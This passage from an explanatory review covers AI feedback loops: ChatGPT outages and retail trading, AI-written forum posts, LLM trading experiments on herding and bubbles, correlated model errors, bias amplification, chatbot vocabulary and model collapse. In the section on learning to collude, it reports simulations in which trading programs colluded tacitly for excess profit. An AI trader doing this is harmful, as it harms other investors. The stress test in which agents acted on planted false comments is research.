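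- A fall of 27.5 per cent in market-level volatility seems very large for a 5.6 per cent fall in retail volume. Professionals may also have lost access to ChatGPT, in which case retail investors weren't responsible for the whole effect.
- In a check that treated the day before each outage as a fake outage, there should have been no effect. The results weren't statistically significant, but the fall in the number of trades came very close to the 10 per cent threshold.
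- Retail orders did not become significantly more or less one-sided. The balance between buying and selling was only steadier when ChatGPT was available, which is weaker evidence of herding than a rush to one side.

The study also has no record of what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered or which accounts traded, so it can't confirm that people who received similar advice made similar trades. It covers one platform, and some people may have switched to another during the outages, which would make the estimates too low. Since the data end in 2024, they can't show how investors respond to newer models.

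### More informed and more alike

Another study used ChatGPT outages and reached a more favourable conclusion. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that informed trading fell during outages, and that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. On this account, ChatGPT helps people find and understand relevant facts, which their trades then bring into the price.

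Both studies could be right, because AI advice can give many investors useful information and the same error. Suppose good news makes a share worth $5 more. With AI help, retail investors understand the news sooner, but the model overstates its importance, so they push the price up by $7 before it falls back by $2. The price reflects the news sooner but is also more volatile. A study of long-run prices would mainly detect the benefit, while one covering the next few days could detect the overreaction.

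Some of the apparent damage could result from better information. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, so they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Xiaoxue He reports that Ecker and colleagues studied questions put to a major AI provider and found that AI use was associated with both more informed trading and lower liquidity. Shares might also move together more because investors are all reacting correctly to the same economic news.

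The best way to distinguish a shared error from shared information is therefore to check whether prices later reverse. A price that moves on real information should stay near its new level, while an overreaction should fade. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling predicted lower returns over the next 15 minutes but higher returns over the next three to five days. This reversal was weaker during outages, which supports the overreaction account. However, the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level at three days and was not significant at five days.

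The March 2026 paper reports that outages had no significant effect on how well retail buying predicted returns. But slides that Xiaoxue He presented in June include a highly significant effect. Heavy retail buying during outages was followed by lower returns over the next three days than heavy buying at normal times. This suggests that people bought less wisely without ChatGPT, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao's account would predict. The estimate is one of several for different time horizons, so it could be due to chance, but it makes a general claim of overreaction harder to support.

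The evidence that ChatGPT makes people trade more alike is thus stronger than the evidence that it makes them trade worse. ChatGPT may also affect individual investors and the market differently. According to Xiaoxue He's summary, Even-Tov and colleagues found that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, with no change in abnormal performance. This suggests that ChatGPT had helped people diversify. Such advice can make each person's savings safer while leading many people to own the same mix of shares.

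Records that link each investor's questions to her later trades would help settle the matter. Researchers could then compare investors who received similar answers with those who received different ones, and check whether the shared advice turned out to be correct.

### Two investor websites

Investors also use AI to write for each other, so the feedback between traders and AI can pass through what they publish. Hirshleifer and colleagues studied articles and posts about US companies on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets from June 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha publishes investment research for subscribers. It pays its authors and requires them to disclose their holdings, and its staff of more than 60 editors reviews every article before publication. WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum where people share jokes and high-risk trades, with no review before posting.

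The researchers used a commercial detector, GPTZero, to estimate the probability that AI had written each text. In their own test on investment writing, it was right 98 per cent of the time. The average probability on Seeking Alpha rose from nearly zero before ChatGPT's release to a peak of 13.7 per cent in late 2023, then fell after the site began to discourage AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets it reached 7.1 per cent by the end of 2024.

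On WallStreetBets, the estimated probability was 44 to 55 per cent higher after periods of heavy retail buying. These increases are relative, so a usual level of 5 per cent would rise to between 7.2 and 7.8 per cent. The mood of AI-written posts strongly predicted the mood of the comments that followed. Over the next five trading days, the shares had unusually high trading volume and higher volatility, and the odds of a 21-day high were 18 per cent above average.

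Together, these findings fit a positive feedback loop that doesn't require a trading algorithm. A rush of buying leads people to publish more AI-written posts, readers pick up the mood of the posts, and some of those readers trade. AI makes it easier for the people publishing the posts to produce persuasive text.

The pattern differed on Seeking Alpha, where authors were 22 per cent more likely to use AI when they wrote about a company for the first time in six months. They also used it more for companies with little news or analyst coverage. The spread of opinions in the comments fell by about 10 per cent over the ten days after AI-written articles. Very optimistic AI-written articles preceded returns of about 0.35 per cent over the following week, with no later reversal. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, and retail investors' purchases became a better guide to future returns.

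Greater agreement therefore isn't always a sign of harmful herding. On Seeking Alpha, it may have come from useful information that resolved people's doubts, and the absence of a price reversal supports this. By the same test, the selling that took place when ChatGPT was available seems less likely to have been based on useful information.

All of these results are associations. On WallStreetBets, excitement about a company could separately cause heavy buying, more AI-written posts and volatile prices, even if the posts influenced nobody. The comparison between Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets also does not isolate the effect of editing, because the sites have different readers. Seeking Alpha's average retail user is 46 years old and has $1.5 million to invest, while WallStreetBets users are generally less sophisticated, which could account for much of the difference in results. An outage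 that stops people from writing posts with AI could provide a better test. If AI-written posts help to spread a mood, it should spread less after a surge in buying during the outage than after an equally large surge at other times.

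## Whether AI traders herd with one another

Investors who ask a chatbot for advice still place their own orders, but AI agents can place orders themselves. Economists disagree about whether a market full of these agents would be calmer or more prone to sudden rushes to buy or sell.

One worry is that AI traders will herd because they rely on so few models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that put one company's share of the world's chatbot use at 80.5 per cent in September 2026. If millions of clients rely on agents built on a handful of models, the same misreading of the news could affect them all. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) adds that models from different companies may also behave alike, and more so as they improve.

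The opposing hope is that AI traders will be less swayed by emotion than people. The Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) starts from John Maynard Keynes's idea that "animal spirits", or spontaneous optimism, drive many human decisions. If AI agents calculate instead of following the crowd, they could make bubbles rarer.

The hope that AI traders won't imitate one another and the worry that they will respond to events in the same way could both be justified. A thousand agents that ignore one another can still all sell at the same moment if they run on the same model.

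### Private hints and other traders' orders

Hansen and Lee tested whether language models imitate other traders by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009, with the models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or pass on an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see the earlier trades and has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time.

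A market maker changes the price after every trade, unlike in the simple cascade model. The price starts at 50, and a purchase raises it to 70 because it suggests the buyer had a good hint. If the next trader has a bad hint, the two hints cancel, so she values the asset at 50 and should sell. With this pricing, traders always do best by following their own hints.

In another version, the market maker sees only a 15 per cent chance that anyone has real information, and so moves the price cautiously. After two purchases the price is still only about 60. But a trader with a hint knows that the information is real, and even if her hint is bad she can work out that the asset is worth about 69. She should ignore her hint and buy, so herding is now the profitable choice.

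Hansen and Lee ran both versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Averaged across the models, the agents followed their hints in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They disregarded their hints and joined a cascade in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for people. When they did, they usually traded against the crowd.

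Hansen and Lee call following one's own hint "rational", but doing so can lose money in the version with the cautious market maker. The agents' written explanations show that they underused the information in other people's trades. When the researchers added a prompt explaining when herding was optimal, the agents herded more, though still reluctantly. This shows that agents can follow instructions to herd, but not that simply telling them to maximise profit would have the same effect.

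The agents' choices also depended on the colors used to label their hints, although the colors had no bearing on the mathematics. The original experiment used white for good hints and blue for bad ones. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, the agents rarely followed their hints.

This is fairly good evidence that these models imitate less than people do, but we can learn little from it about common response, because a computer drew each agent's hint separately and the agents' errors were therefore independent. If agents read the same news through the same model, they may in effect all have the same hint. Agents that trust their own readings would then all trade alike. Hansen and Lee leave this problem to future research.

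### Bubbles in markets of language models

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) let agents trade with each other for 30 rounds, starting each agent with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. After the last round, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, the same return as cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

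Henning and colleagues tested six models in markets of 20 identical agents and compared them with 19 markets of people. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, prices stayed close to the asset's fundamental value of 14. The other results fit less well with the paper's overall conclusion of near-rational pricing. Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 produced bubble-like price rises, so the researchers classed them as closest to human behaviour. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, prices were well below 14.

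Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, adapted this market for 14 models and reached a different conclusion. On average, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as they do in human experiments. Like human traders, the agents were also more likely to sell shares on which they had made a gain, and they expected recent price rises to continue. A 10 per cent rise in the latest round raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about four to six percentage points.

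Unlike many human investors, the agents also traded readily on their forecasts. This strengthens the feedback loop, because mistaken forecasts turn into orders with less hesitation.

The table compares typical pricing errors in the two experiments, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from 14:

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
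| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | 0.03 |

The choice of model matters, since one update to Llama nearly eliminated its error. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did much worse in the second experiment than in the first. The bubbles Ouyang and Sui found resembled human bubbles more in shape than in size, since even their worst model had about half the error of the people in the earlier experiment.

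Prompts are another likely cause. Ouyang and Sui added instructions that encouraged or discouraged particular habits of thought. Their results, which appear to be average prices, were about 17 with the standard prompt, 22.3 when the prompt encouraged agents to chase price trends, and 15.4 when it told them to concentrate on the asset's value. The standard prompt already described the agent as rational and stated that a share was worth exactly 14, so agents overpaid despite being told the correct value, as people do when they expect to resell at a higher price.

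The rules also differed. Ouyang and Sui used 20 rounds instead of 30, and had the agents practise for three rounds and write down lessons for themselves. Neither team varied these features one at a time. Henning and colleagues also ran only three markets with each model, so some of the difference in results may be due to chance.

### Accurate forecasters can join a bubble

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market with much stronger positive feedback. Six agents forecast a price for 50 rounds, and their forecasts determine it:

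price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

The 3 is a dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5 per cent interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's value. But if everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.5, so a mistaken forecast turns out nearly right when everyone shares it. If agents expect recent rises to continue strongly, the price can keep climbing until forecasts reach their cap of 1,000.

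Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in markets of identical agents. They counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. This test is far stricter than that of Ouyang and Sui, who counted any price above the asset's value. Five models produced bubbles, and four of those did so every time. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast the correct value or very close to it. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. In the original experiment, published in 2008, people produced bubbles in five of six markets.

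Saxena and colleagues argue that, to form bubbles, an agent must be skilled enough to extrapolate a trend but not so skilled that it works out the asset's value. This would explain why the least capable models did not produce the most bubbles. Qwen3-14B fits this pattern, as it formed bubbles with its reasoning switched on and none with it off.

They then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Bubbles formed in 52 per cent of runs, some after 25 calm rounds, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Henning and colleagues had also seen a bubble in one of their three mixed markets.

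The scoring rule helps to explain why a careful forecaster might join in. Agents earn up to 1,300 points a round for how accurately they forecast the price, rather than the asset's true value, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. Suppose five agents forecast 70 and the sixth forecasts the true value of 60. The price is 67.9, so the sixth agent earns nothing and the others earn nearly 1,200 each.

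When Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it started by forecasting the correct value but soon switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned more than they did, and bubbles formed slightly faster and burst sooner. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but more cautiously. It earned less than the Qwen agents, and the average time from a bubble's start to its peak rose from 6.6 rounds to 9.2.

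Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the pricing formula, which was not in the prompt, so the model had probably learned about the experiment in training. That may have helped it forecast correctly among copies of itself. The researchers also tested only one combination of six different models. Their results show that adding variety can make a market less predictable, but not how often it would.

### A run on a fund

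In these markets, a trader can profit by correctly guessing where the price will go, but in a run, each investor's loss depends directly on how many others leave. Suppose AI agents have invested in a fund and can redeem their shares for cash. If many redeem at once, the fund may have to sell assets at low prices, and the investors who stay bear the loss, as in a bank run.

Q-learning agents could in principle all redeem even when the fund's investments are strong. One possible cause is the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience with an option stops an agent from trying it again, even when it would turn out well.

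An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

1. Redeeming always pays 1. Staying pays 1.5 if most other investors stay and 0.4 if most of them leave.
2. Early in training, the agents try actions almost at random. One agent currently estimates that staying is worth 1.2, so it stays, but most of the others happen to leave and it receives 0.4.
3. The agent averages the new result with its old estimate, which falls to 0.8. Redeeming now looks better, so the agent redeems.
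4. Because it no longer stays, it gets no new evidence about staying, and the estimate of 0.8 remains. If the estimate had been too high, the agent would have kept staying and discovered the error.
5. As more agents go through this, most investors leave, and staying really does pay only 0.4.

At this point, occasional experiments don't end the run, because an agent that stays alone gets 0.4 and learns that leaving was better. The agents would all do better if they all stayed, but none can discover this alone. The run can happen without any agent copying another.

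A language model might avoid this trap, because it can reason from a description of the fund without first losing money. But if it predicts that most other investors will redeem, redeeming is the better choice for it too.

### Learning to collude

Learning traders can also reach the opposite outcome and cooperate at other people's expense. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, trading programs learned to collude without communicating and made more profit than competition would normally allow. Hansen and Lee distinguish such collusion from herding, which they define as uncoordinated imitation.

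Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four, the price reaches $108 and each makes $16. If each holds back and buys three, the price reaches only $106 and each makes $18. Either could make $20.25 by buying 4.5 shares while the other buys three, so the arrangement lasts only if something deters cheating, such as the threat that the other will trade more aggressively in later rounds.

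Traders colluding in this way behave alike, as a herd does, but the price moves too little instead of too much. A regulator who looked only for sudden rushes to buy or sell would miss this collusion.

### Errors that do not average out

None of these experiments measures how similar the mistakes of different models are. Ross and colleagues do this by splitting each agent's trades into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have an average correlation of ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of the average remainder across *N* agents is

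(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 1,000 independent agents, the variance would be about 0.00002, but with this correlation it can't fall below 0.010, which is about half the variance of a single agent.

The estimates come from seven models' responses to 64 market scenarios. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a developer made no clear difference. This suggests that buying models from several suppliers offers limited protection, as the research on correlated wrong answers also found. But the 21 pairs come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

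A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more risk, either. The risk depends on ρσ², and more capable models may also make smaller errors. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results show that correlation rises with capability, but not that ρσ² does.

They also simulated a market in which the value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model. When the agents received an accurate signal of the value, acting alike moved the price toward it, so the price tracked the value more closely as agents made up more of the market.

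The result reversed when every agent also received eight comments a round claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the signal is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that trusts the signal buys, while one that believes the comments puts the value at 96 or less and sells. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, moved the price in the right direction 42 per cent of the time.

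Agents that are accurate on their own can therefore raise risk when they rely on the same false information. This was a severe test, since the comments were unanimous and included an instruction to trade on the lower value. The result is also stronger evidence about shared information than about shared models, because agents built on ten different models could all make the same mistake if they believed the same comments.

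### When model concentration matters

Kohli tried to separate these causes by simulating AI agents that manage household savings. The agents are sets of equations, not language models. They hold 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from real US data for 1990 to 2022.

Kohli first asks how many independent decision-makers a very large number of clients amounts to. The answer in the model is

1/[(1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)].

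Here *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models. *H* measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for many small providers. Kohli takes ρ as 0.48 from the results of Ross and colleagues, and *H* as 0.66 from chatbot use. If *h* is 0.4, millions of clients amount to about two independent investors, and spreading them evenly over countless providers would raise this only to 3.5. However, the value of *h* is an assumption, and *H* is based on how many people use each chatbot, which is a poor guide to how much money follows its advice.

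Concentration didn't increase sudden selling across the whole market in the simulation, despite the apparent danger, because most advice moved money between shares. If a model advises its clients to sell bank shares and buy carmakers' shares, they crowd into the same shares, but the overall market changes little.

Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic risk controls. Half of the simulated agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30 per cent had a rule to halve them after a loss of 15 per cent. These rules cut all of an agent's holdings at once, regardless of the model's assessment of each company, and the resulting fall in prices can trigger further sales. In a simplified version, Kohli shows that an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the loop gain, as in the earlier example of nervous investors. The main simulation is more stable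 because each extra sale moves the price less than the one before.

Kohli measures the danger by the fall that agents cause in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. This fall was 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those with older automated advisers that acted on the same views but reviewed each client monthly. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would miss the risk.

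Concentration did matter when one provider made an error. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when the error affected a provider with 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent whether or not it was concentrated. Using a variety of models therefore protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a false report that affects every model.

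The finding that concentration doesn't cause market-wide selling depends on how the simulation treats advice. Each client has a set share of savings in equities, and the agent's views shift it only slightly. An agent that could tell clients to leave the stock market might produce a different result. The ChatGPT outages are also some evidence against the finding, since volatility shared by the whole market fell sharply when people lost access to one model.

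Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the low point of the 2008 crisis slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the end. The other investors in these replays do not react however far the agents push the price, because their decisions are fixed in the historical returns.

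### Markets without people

Nearly all of this research leaves out markets where people and AI agents trade with each other. Henning and colleagues ran separate markets for people and agents. Hansen and Lee, and Saxena and colleagues, compared their agents with people who had taken part in experiments more than 15 years earlier. Ouyang and Sui used only agents, which they list as a limitation.

Such experiments can measure how strongly agents react to each other, which is one part of the loop gain in a mixed market, but not how strongly people react to agents or agents to people. As the example of traders and programs showed, two groups that are each stable alone can be unstable together.

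It is also unsafe to predict how a mixed market will behave from how each group behaves alone. In the forecasting market, people's bubbles took about 16 rounds to peak and then lost half their height in three. Qwen3-14B's bubbles took about seven rounds to form and nearly nine to fall by half. If three people and three agents shared a market, either group might determine how fast bubbles grew and collapsed. GPT-5 Mini forecast almost perfectly among copies of itself but chased the trend when grouped with traders other than its copies, so testing it only among copies would not have revealed the trend-chasing.

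## Human biases and language that pass through models and return

Few of the trading experiments let people and AI models influence each other. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a much simpler task to trace such influence from people to a model and back to people. They showed 50 people 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder and half happier, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

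The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified about 65 per cent of 300 new arrays as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. When they trained the network on correct answers instead, it was right 96 per cent of the time, so the task wasn't too hard for it.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Participants were right only 63 per cent of the time, and when answers contain little other information, a slight bias towards one answer helps to predict them. Suppose the answers are random, except that 53 per cent are "sad". A program that always answers "sad" matches 53 per cent of them, while one that answers "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time matches only 50.2 per cent, so training that minimises errors favours the first program. When Glickman and Sharot used random labels with this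 bias, the network classified every array as sad. Its bias stayed at 3 points when they used nearly correct labels with the same bias.

Fifty new people then judged 150 arrays alone and 300 more with the network as an adviser. For each of the 300, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers matter most because they came before the network's. Alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the network, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4 per cent in the last.

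For comparison, another 50 people took the network's place and learned from the first group's answers. They answered "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, which was not clearly different from the first group's rate. They then advised 50 more people. In two further versions, with 50 people each, the researchers misled participants about who the adviser was.

| Actual adviser | What participants were told | Increase in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer when the adviser disagreed |
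|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| person | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| person | person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

People were nearly three times as likely to defer to another person's answers when they thought the answers came from an AI. Both this belief and the network's stronger bias contributed to what they learned.

The experiment covers only one pass through the loop, because the researchers did not retrain the network on the last group's answers. The bias averaged 6 points in the people the network advised, about twice the 3 points in the first group. It might not double again, because the network's bias can't grow beyond the point where it calls every array sad, and people might stop trusting an adviser that did so. The advised group had no overall bias beforehand, so the network gave them a new bias rather than enlarging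 an existing one.

### Accurate advice spreads too

Glickman and Sharot also asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms, for 30 trials per algorithm. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made equally large errors in both directions. Again, people gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

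With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, longer contact with the biased algorithm produced a bias of 5 points, while longer contact with the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points. The same kind of learning can therefore spread either errors or improvements. People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equal measured influence.

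In this task, people absorbed only a small part of the algorithm's bias. If a model only reproduced the bias of the people it learned from, a loop like this would soon die out. In the face experiment, the network amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. Cleaner data might therefore weaken the loop even if people trusted the model just as much.

A third experiment, with 100 people, used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the images were of White men. They asked participants to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. Participants picked the White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. The experiments did not establish how long any of these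 effects last.

### Words that chatbots favour

Researchers can look for longer-lasting effects in language by tracking the same words over many years. Written text is of limited use for this because models may have written some of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If "delve" becomes more common in such abstracts, scientists may have adopted the word or just pasted in a chatbot's sentences.

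Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used podcasts to avoid this problem. They later extended the study to April 2026. They kept about 825,000 of more than a million episodes, selecting those that had at least two speakers and sounded unscripted. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had several GPT models edit human-written texts and recorded which words became more common.

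They then estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control. This is a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the target word's use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If use of the target word later diverges from use of the mix, the release is a plausible cause.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above the synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. These words showed no such rise when the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, fake release dates.

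Yakura and colleagues also tested the mechanism in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58 per cent of descriptions and the alternative in 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that chatbots can change which words people use, but it tested this only over a few minutes and with words they already knew.

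Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They compared 20 words associated with AI with synonyms such as "explore" and "examine". The frequency of the AI-associated words rose by about 23 per cent on average, while that of the synonyms rose by about 3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. But six of the 20 became less common, including "crucial" and "realm". Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards, so his and his guests' habits could account for part of the result. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

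The longer podcast records show that people can stop copying a chatbot's words. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 per cent below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 30 per cent below it in business podcasts. By then "delve" was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Speakers who avoid a word because it sounds like a chatbot provide negative feedback. Less conspicuous words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common.

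Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a GPT model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the originals. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1 per cent more common in the news on average, while words chosen for comparison became 4.5 per cent less common. This suggests that one model can push many languages in the same direction. But journalists may have used AI to write some of the articles, so this study is weaker evidence than the podcasts that people have changed their own vocabulary.

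Users also influence models within a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that, in eight languages, people adapted their wording to a language model about as much as to another person, while models adapted to people more than people do to each other. People also shape models' preferences through training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites evidence that chatbots overuse certain words partly because they are trained on human ratings of their answers. The tastes of a small group of raters can therefore spread to many more people.

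None of this proves that language as a whole is becoming less varied. *Human--LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites one study in which people's news writing had a more varied vocabulary than any tested model's, and another in which models' texts were more varied than students'. Using a chatbot might therefore narrow a journalist's vocabulary but widen a student's.

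### Fewer public answers

People also affect later models by what they stop writing. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public, and the archive has been useful both to people and to companies training models. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else can read, correct or improve the answer.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, tested whether ChatGPT had reduced activity on the site. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was worse at mathematics. Activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to these sites. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues that also found a fall in Stack Overflow questions after ChatGPT's release, but no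 effect on Reddit.

These comparisons matter because the site was already shrinking when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports monthly question counts from the site's public database. The count peaked at 207,169 in March 2014 and had fallen to 109,120 by November 2022. It then fell to 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. The true fall is probably steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete old ones.

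AI may not have caused all of Stack Overflow's decline. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. The early comparisons with other sites are good evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity, but they can't show how much of the later collapse it caused. Experts also have less reason to visit a site with few questions, so the decline may lead to further decline.

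Some lost questions matter more than others. If programmers take routine questions to a chatbot and difficult ones to the forum, later models lose mostly repetitive material. *Beyond Code* cites research on another knowledge-sharing site where questions became more complex after ChatGPT's release. The greater danger is with new software. A model can answer questions about an old programming tool from years of public discussion, but a tool released this year has no such archive. Companies could learn about it from users' private chats, official documentation or automatic tests. But outsiders can't read the chats, and a user who says "thanks" may not have checked that the answer works. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore warn that the shift to chatbots will limit the open data that people and models can learn from.

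### Model collapse

As human text becomes scarcer, models may learn more from text that other models wrote. Liapis and Panagopoulos summarise a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, which showed that repeated, indiscriminate training on generated data causes model collapse, in which rare features of the original data disappear.

Suppose a model learns to describe a large house from 100 descriptions by people, of which 99 use "big" and one uses "palatial". The model then uses "palatial" 1 per cent of the time. It writes 100 new descriptions, and engineers train a second model on those alone. The probability that "palatial" is missing from all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, the second model never uses it, and no later model in the chain can bring it back. If it appears twice, the second model uses it 2 per cent of the time, but a later model may still lose it. The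 probability that the word has disappeared is 53 per cent after two rounds and more than 80 per cent after ten.

A larger sample protects this word but not rarer ones. With 10,000 descriptions in each round, a word that appears only once still has the same 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round.

If engineers instead keep the human descriptions and add each model's 100 to them, the original use of "palatial" stays in the data, so no model gives it a probability of zero. The word's frequency still drifts, but each new batch is a smaller share of the total and changes it less. Over any number of rounds, the total drift is typically smaller than the drift from a single round of replacement. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse when generated data are added to human data instead of replacing them.

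This is a strong reply to the claim that any training on generated text ends in collapse. But it depends on keeping the human text, and old text can't describe new events or software. Yakura and colleagues add that new human language is no longer independent of models, because people have begun to pick up words from chatbots. If people stopped saying "palatial" because chatbots never used it, fresh human data would not restore it. The podcast results suggest that this dependence is still partial, since most words that ChatGPT underused did not become rarer in speech, and people turned against "delve" after adopting it.

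### The lock-in hypothesis

Beliefs could pass through models and return in the same way as words. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who now hold them more confidently. In their account, a population can eventually settle on a false belief that contrary evidence can hardly change.

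They support this with a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy but unbiased measurements. The AI combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result, and each user combines that report with her own measurements. The weight λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. Everyone makes the same mistake of treating the other side's belief as independent evidence. The outcome depends on the product

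(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

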